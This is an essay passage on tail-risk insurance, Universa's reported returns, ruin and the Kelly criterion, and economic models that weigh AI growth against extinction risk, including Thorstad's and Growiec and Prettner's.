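The gain of 0.67 points depends on the insurance payouts in two years, 2002 and 2008. In each of the 18 ordinary years, the insured portfolio fell 3% behind shares alone. Together, those years would have left it with 58% of the wealth that shares alone would have produced. The payouts multiplied its relative wealth by about 1.36 in 2002 and 1.45 in 2008, so it finished 13% ahead. If the insurance had paid out only in 2008, the portfolio would have finished 19% behind.

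Spitznagel chose the 900% payoff so that the insurance would return exactly 0% on average. In *Those Wonderful Tenbaggers* (2017), he says that he adjusted the payoff slightly after the fact for each period to keep the average at 0%, which no buyer could have done in advance. He also shows that over the hundred years to 2016, the 3% allocation still broke even when the insurance lost about 20% a year on average, and that allocations between 2% and 4% gave similar results in the 20-year test. So a buyer can overpay somewhat for the insurance and still gain, as in the dice game.

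### What crash insurance costs

The closest traded equivalent is a put option, a contract that pays when shares fall below a set price. The investment writer William Bernstein makes a rough test of puts in Advisor Perspectives' *Of Black Swans and White Chipmunks* (2023). He starts with Spitznagel's example of a one-month put that cost about 90 cents and paid $60 in October 2008. Bernstein supposes a fund spent 1% of its assets on such puts every month from July 1926. The index fell by more than 20% in only five of the 1,163 months. If the puts paid out only in those five months, the insured fund would have earned 1.09% a year, compared with 10.26% for shares alone. If they paid out in all 23 months when the index fell by more than 15%, the fund would have earned 12.64%.

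These results mostly reflect the price of the puts. With five payouts, the puts return an average of about −71% a month, and with 23 they return about +33%. Bernstein calls the exercise a bit of a cartoon, and real option prices also change from month to month.

His stronger evidence is a large body of research showing that investors who sell this kind of protection earn generous long-run returns. If the sellers profit, the buyers' average return is below zero, so Spitznagel's 0% looks too high. The strategy can still work with an average loss on the protection of up to about 20% on his hundred-year figures, but a negative average return leaves very little room for a careless buyer. Spitznagel himself warns, in an interview published as SALT's *Investing for Financial Storms*, that buying puts without managing them properly can be very costly.

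More recent evidence is more favorable to Spitznagel. Dubach (2026), in *Long Volatility Premium*, reports 40 years of data from the investment firm One River, in which adding puts raised the S&P 500's total return and made its falls smaller. The strategy holds extra exposure to shares to offset the ordinary bet against them that every put contains, leaving mainly the part that pays in a crash. Some of the extra return may therefore come from four decades in which shares did well.

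Real crash protection also pays out at different times from the insurance in Spitznagel's test. In 2022 the S&P 500 lost about 18%, enough to trigger the imaginary insurance's 900% return. But Bloomberg News' *Why One Firm's 3,612% Return Is Drawing the Ire of Hedge Funds* reports that shares fell too gradually for most crash-protection funds to pay out. In 2020 the index finished the year up, so the imaginary insurance would have paid nothing, but Universa had one of its best years.

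### Universa's 3,612%

Universa reported a return of 3,612% for March 2020, and *How to trade like the investor who made $1bn in a day* gives 4,144% for the whole first quarter. Universa measured its return on "required invested capital", the sum needed to hold its positions over the period. Neither figure is a return on clients' total investments, which were much larger. Bloomberg News points out that a 3,612% return on the roughly $6 billion that Universa then listed as assets would have meant a profit of $217 billion.

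Aaron Brown compares reporting the 4,144% return to a homeowner who pays $100 a month for insurance, loses a $250,000 house to fire and reports a return of 249,900%. In Bloomberg Opinion's *Those Astronomical Returns Aren't What They Seem*, he recalculates the return as a gain of 12.8% on the client's whole portfolio. He estimates the cost at 0.22% of the portfolio in each month without a crash, or about 2.6% a year. Universa estimates it at about 1.7%, according to someone who heard its sales pitch.

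A gain of 12.8% is still excellent in a month when the S&P 500 lost about 12%. Other crash-protection funds helped their clients much less. Institutional Investor's *If You Used This Hedging Strategy You'd Be Sleeping at Night* cites a comparison from Universa's letter, in which a portfolio with 3.33% in an index of such funds and the rest in shares lost 11.4% that month. On those figures, an investor's result depends heavily on which fund they choose, and ordinary investors cannot easily invest in Universa's.

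Universa reported in a January 2023 letter that a portfolio with 98% in the S&P 500 and 2% in its fund would have earned 11.8% a year over 15 years, against 9.6% for the index. That is a much larger gain than in Spitznagel's 2017 test. But Universa calculated these returns for a model client who rebalanced every quarter, and it tailors its protection to each client, so actual results may differ.

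The starting date also helps, because the 15 years begin just before the crash of 2008. Brown estimates that by March 2020, a client who joined at the start of 2008 had paid a little over 12 years of premiums and collected about 25 years' worth, while a client who joined a year later had paid about 11 years of premiums and collected five years' worth.

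## From bankruptcy to extinction and AI risk

Spitznagel uses the die to choose investments. Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who has advised Universa, extends the same reasoning from bankruptcy to extinction. In his work on the precautionary principle and in the essay "The Logic of Risk Taking", Taleb argues that ordinary cost-benefit analysis fails when a gamble carries a risk of ruin, because no later gain can make up for the loss. If a hundred people each spend a day at a casino and one goes bust, the other ninety-nine can carry on, but a person who goes every day and goes bust on day 28 can't gamble on any later day.

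A civilisation that accepts a 1% chance of extinction every year has only a 37% chance of lasting a century. Anyone who weighed each year on its own would badly underestimate the danger, because a 1% risk may look small beside a large benefit.

That is a reason to count all the years, which cost-benefit analysis can do. In the delivery-robot example, expected value favoured the safe route once it covered the robot's whole working life. Ford, who criticised Peters's theory with Kay, objects that treating ruin as a special case has implausible consequences. A gambler with an edge but limited cash must leave when the cash runs out, but it would be odd to need a new theory of choice because the casino refuses credit cards. An asteroid could also end civilisation, so if any possibility of ruin overrode all other concerns, people would have to abandon all other work to deal with asteroids.

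### Cowen's double-or-nothing game

The economist Tyler Cowen put an extreme version of the problem to Sam Bankman-Fried in *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)*, a Conversations with Tyler interview published in March 2022. At the time, Bankman-Fried ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was a leading donor to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. He had just said he felt very strongly that a utilitarian should be risk-neutral about social welfare. Cowen offered him a 51% chance of a second Earth and a 49% chance that everything disappears, and asked whether he would keep playing double or nothing.

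Bankman-Fried wanted to assume that the two Earths could not interact, because otherwise people on the first might have settled the second anyway. When Cowen suggested that playing repeatedly would leave nothing, Bankman-Fried answered that it might lead to an enormously valuable existence.

Each play multiplies the expected value by 2 × 0.51, or 1.02, so ten plays multiply it by about 1.22. The chance of surviving all ten is 0.51^10, or 0.12%. About one player in 840 ends with 1,024 Earths, and the rest end with none. The median outcome is zero after two plays.

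A risk-neutral player has no reason to refuse, because the one huge success outweighs the 839 failures. The number of failures is not a further objection, since the odds already include it. The difficulty is knowing when to stop. An eleventh play raises the expected value, as does a twelfth, and so on, so a risk-neutral player never has a reason to make any play the last. But a player who never stops will lose everything with probability one.

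FTX collapsed in November 2022, and Constantin argues in *Why Infinite Coin-Flipping is Bad* that Bankman-Fried's reasoning about risk was wrong even on his own terms. One objection is that donors fund the best projects first, so the second billion dollars does less good than the first, and even a completely altruistic donor should not be risk-neutral about dollars. This is a good answer to someone gambling with a charitable fortune, but it doesn't address Cowen's game, where the stakes are Earths rather than dollars.

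Constantin also objects to basing decisions on vanishingly unlikely successes. Many people will agree, but she overstates the point by saying that scenarios with zero probability still count towards expected value, when they add nothing to it. After ten plays the successful path still has a probability of about 1 in 840. The probability reaches zero only for a player who never stops, and that player's expected final wealth is also zero.

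Diminishing returns could apply to Earths as well. If the value of the world is the square root of the number of Earths, one play is worth 0.51 × √2, or about 0.72, compared with 1 for not playing, so the player refuses. But Cowen gave the philosopher William MacAskill a version with better odds, a 90% chance of doubling and a 10% chance of destruction, repeated 200 times. The square-root player values each play at 0.9 × √2, or 1.27 times the present value, and accepts all 200. If 500 worlds each played this game, on average only one would remain after 59 plays. The chance that a given world survives all 200 is about 7 in 10 billion.

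Putting a ceiling on value does give the player a reason to stop. Suppose that $w$ Earths are worth $w/(1+w)$, which is always less than 1. At 90% odds, the player gains from the first two plays, is indifferent about the third and refuses the fourth. But someone who already had sixteen Earths would refuse a 10% risk of losing them, however many more they could win. Many utilitarians dislike this, because it makes an extra life worth less merely because many other people exist.

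Infinite or undefined expected values may be a separate reason to depart from risk neutrality. Bankman-Fried told Cowen that expected values become very hard to handle once infinite value is possible, and some gambles have no well-defined expected value even when every prize is finite. *The Unexpected Value of the Future* (2026) considers whether people need some sensitivity to risk to compare their moral options at all, though it does not endorse that solution in the end.

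Some admirers of Peters propose a different solution for longtermists, people who give great moral weight to the distant future. Longtermists would judge one-off gambles by expected value and repeated, multiplicative ones by what happens over time. Ford replies that any finite series of gambles can be rewritten as a single bet, just as two rolls of the die can. Under the proposal, a longtermist should therefore refuse ten plays of Cowen's first game but accept a single bet with the same overall odds and prizes.

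### A stake nobody can divide

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, applied the Kelly criterion to technology in a 2023 essay. He grants that most new technologies are very good bets. Although some cause harm, a world in which people invent medicines and refrigerants is far better than one in which nobody tries, and excessive caution about nuclear power and housing also did great damage. But a sensible gambler never stakes everything, even on a great bet, and Alexander thinks that developing a technology that could destroy the world means staking everything.

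For a double-or-nothing bet with a 51% chance of winning, the Kelly stake is 2% of wealth. With a 99.9% chance, it is 99.8%. The player never stakes everything unless winning is certain. Humanity can't stake only part of its survival on an AI system that might kill everyone, so the Kelly criterion would rule out the system even if the chance of extinction were one in a trillion.

Some of Alexander's critics reply that the Kelly criterion assumes logarithmic utility. Constantin correctly answers that it can be derived from repeated betting alone, but that derivation applies to a player who can always bet again with a smaller bankroll. After extinction there are no more rounds in which a better growth rate could help.

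Another reply is that AI research consists of many smaller bets. Developers can build one system, see how it behaves, and then decide whether to build a stronger one. This resembles the remedy in the dice game, which is to keep most of one's wealth in cash, and it works as long as people can survive failures and learn from them. It does not help with the first system capable of causing extinction, because nobody would be left to learn from a bad result.

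Critics also point out that stopping carries risks. A country that gives up AI may only let less careful developers build it instead, and advanced AI might help prevent other disasters. Alexander's casino comparison is weakest here, because a gambler who leaves the table keeps their money whatever the other players do.

Insurance, a remedy in the dice game, helps even less here because humanity has no outside insurer. People can spend money on prevention, which makes extinction less likely. Settlements beyond the Earth would be the closest equivalent of splitting the stake into separate pots. They could survive an asteroid hitting the Earth, but a hostile AI might be able to reach them.

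### When every policy can end at zero

Because a geometric average multiplies outcomes together, a single possible outcome of zero makes the average zero. Policies with a 1% and a 99% chance of extinction therefore both score zero, as does doing nothing, since a nuclear war or an asteroid might end humanity anyway. The geometric average cannot rank any of these policies, although it clearly ranks the stakes on Spitznagel's die.

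Spitznagel's other measures, the median and the fifth percentile, do slightly better because both distinguish a 1% risk from a 99% risk. But the fifth-percentile outcome is survival whether the risk is 1% or 4%, and extinction whether it is 6% or 60%. Similarly, the median outcome is survival at any risk below 50% and extinction at any risk above it.

One fix is to choose the policy with the lowest chance of extinction and use growth only to break ties. This correctly ranks a policy with a 1% risk above one with a 99% risk. But it would also mean giving up every future improvement in medicine and living standards to reduce the risk from 1% to 0.999999%. People accept small risks to their own survival for other benefits, for example when they drive to see a friend.

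Weighing a small change in risk against a large benefit requires treating extinction as a finite loss. This returns to the cost-benefit analysis that Taleb rejects for ruin, and the size of the loss will depend heavily on how long humanity would otherwise last.

### Surviving into more danger

It is natural to think that a high risk of extinction makes reducing that risk more valuable. The philosopher David Thorstad disputes this in *High risk, low reward*, starting from a deliberately simple model. Every century of human life has the same value $v$, and every century carries the same risk $r$ of extinction. The expected value of the future is then

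$$v\left[(1-r) + (1-r)^2 + \dots\right] = \frac{v(1-r)}{r}.$$

If the risk of extinction is 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries, while at 0.1% it is worth nearly a thousand. So in this model extinction is a finite loss as long as the risk stays constant, even for someone who values distant generations as highly as the present one.

Suppose people halve this century's extinction risk from 20% to 10%. The chance of survival rises by 10 percentage points, and survival is worth five centuries (this one and four expected later ones), so the gain is half a century. Halving a risk of 2% adds only one percentage point, but survival is then worth fifty centuries, so the gain is again half a century. Eliminating this century's risk is worth exactly one century, whatever the starting risk.

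The result also holds if reductions are measured in percentage points instead of proportions. Cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth a twentieth of a century when the risk is 20% and half a century when it is 2%. If later centuries are more valuable, all the figures rise, but pessimism damages the case more. For example, if the value of a century grows with the square of time, a 10% proportional cut in this century's risk is worth about 50,000 times the value of the present century when the risk is 0.2%, but only 4.5 times when it is 20%.

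The case for an enormous gain is stronger if the danger is temporary. If extinction risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century afterwards, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 16 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts twenty centuries, the same cut is worth 0.4 centuries. Thorstad compares someone who faces a 20% daily chance of death over a weekend with someone who faces it for a year. The first should try very hard to survive, but the second will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

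Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass quickly. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that it will, using an economic model in which societies spend more on safety as they grow richer and value extra consumption less. Thorstad replies that the greatest dangers come from technology more than from consumption, and that safety technology can be dangerous too, since a machine that deflects asteroids away from Earth could also deflect them towards it.

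Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI itself ends the dangerous period, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single agent able to manage the risks. This is a large omission if the danger is AI. Someone can accept all of his equations and still think it enormously valuable to survive the arrival of advanced AI if they expect safety afterwards, but not if they expect each new generation of AI to be as dangerous as the last.

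### Pricing the gamble

Economists who still use expected utility can rank policies that all carry some extinction risk. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) compare a world without transformative AI, growing at 1.75% a year, with one in which AI does every economically valuable task better than people and consumption might grow at 30%. In their scenario, everyone dies immediately if the AI's goals conflict with human survival. They ask how high a risk of extinction a planner acting for humanity would accept.

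Their planner has the utility function

$$u(c) = \frac{c^{1-\theta}-1}{1-\theta},$$

where $c$ is consumption as a multiple of the subsistence level and a higher $\theta$ means more aversion to risk. At $\theta = 1$ this becomes $\ln c$. The planner also discounts future utility at a fixed annual rate. With AI growth of 30%, the highest acceptable risks are:

| Discount rate | Logarithmic utility ($\theta = 1$) | $\theta = 2$ |
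|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 88% | 0.0002% |
| 1% | 69% | 0.0007% |
| 3% | 45% | 0.0012% |
| 5% | 34% | 0.0013% |

Logarithmic utility allows this, even though Bernoulli's player would do anything to avoid zero wealth, because the logarithm here applies to what people consume while they are alive. Growiec and Prettner give death a utility of zero, the same as living at subsistence. Extinction is then a finite loss, and a logarithm has no upper limit, so fast enough growth can outweigh even a very large risk. More patient planners accept more risk, because extinction would come at once and most of the rewards come later.

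At $\theta = 2$, utility is $1 - 1/c$ and can never exceed 1. Growiec and Prettner consider this degree of risk aversion realistic and use it as their baseline, so they say that AI should go ahead only if the risk is below about 1 in 100,000. They report that several leaders of AI companies have put the risk at about 10–25%. At that level of risk, the planner with $\theta = 2$ would stop those companies, while the planner with logarithmic utility would let them continue.

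The strict limit depends heavily on how far above subsistence people are assumed to start. The published risks imply a starting point of about 47,000 times the subsistence level, as if someone spending $47,000 a year could survive on one dollar a year. With $\theta = 2$, such a person already has 99.998% of the highest possible utility. AI could add almost nothing to that, so no growth rate could justify a risk above about 1 in 47,000. The same assumption makes an extra year of life worth about 47,000 times a year's consumption, which is hard to believe. If people instead start at ten times subsistence, the planner with $\theta = 2$ and a 3% discount rate accepts a risk of about 5.5%, and the logarithmic planner accepts about 77%.

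Economist Charles Jones's 2024 model of AI growth and existential risk also includes the possibility that AI cures diseases and reduces mortality. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that this always makes the gamble more attractive. It matters most when utility has a ceiling, because an extra year of life is still valuable to someone who has no use for more consumption. Suppose one percentage point of the 3% discount rate represents the annual chance of dying, and AI halves that chance. Even at $\theta = 2$, the acceptable extinction risk rises to about 17%. This calculation considers only people who are already alive. Longtermists would object that extinction, unlike ordinary deaths, also prevents every later generation from existing.

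The logarithmic planner would accept a 45% risk if there were no safer way to get the growth, but would also give up 87.5% of consumption, every year for ever, to remove a 10% risk. This sacrifice is smaller than it sounds, because at 30% growth the remaining eighth would be back to today's level in about seven years. The planner's willingness to make it is still a strong case for spending far more on AI safety before taking the gamble, even on the assumptions most favourable to taking it.
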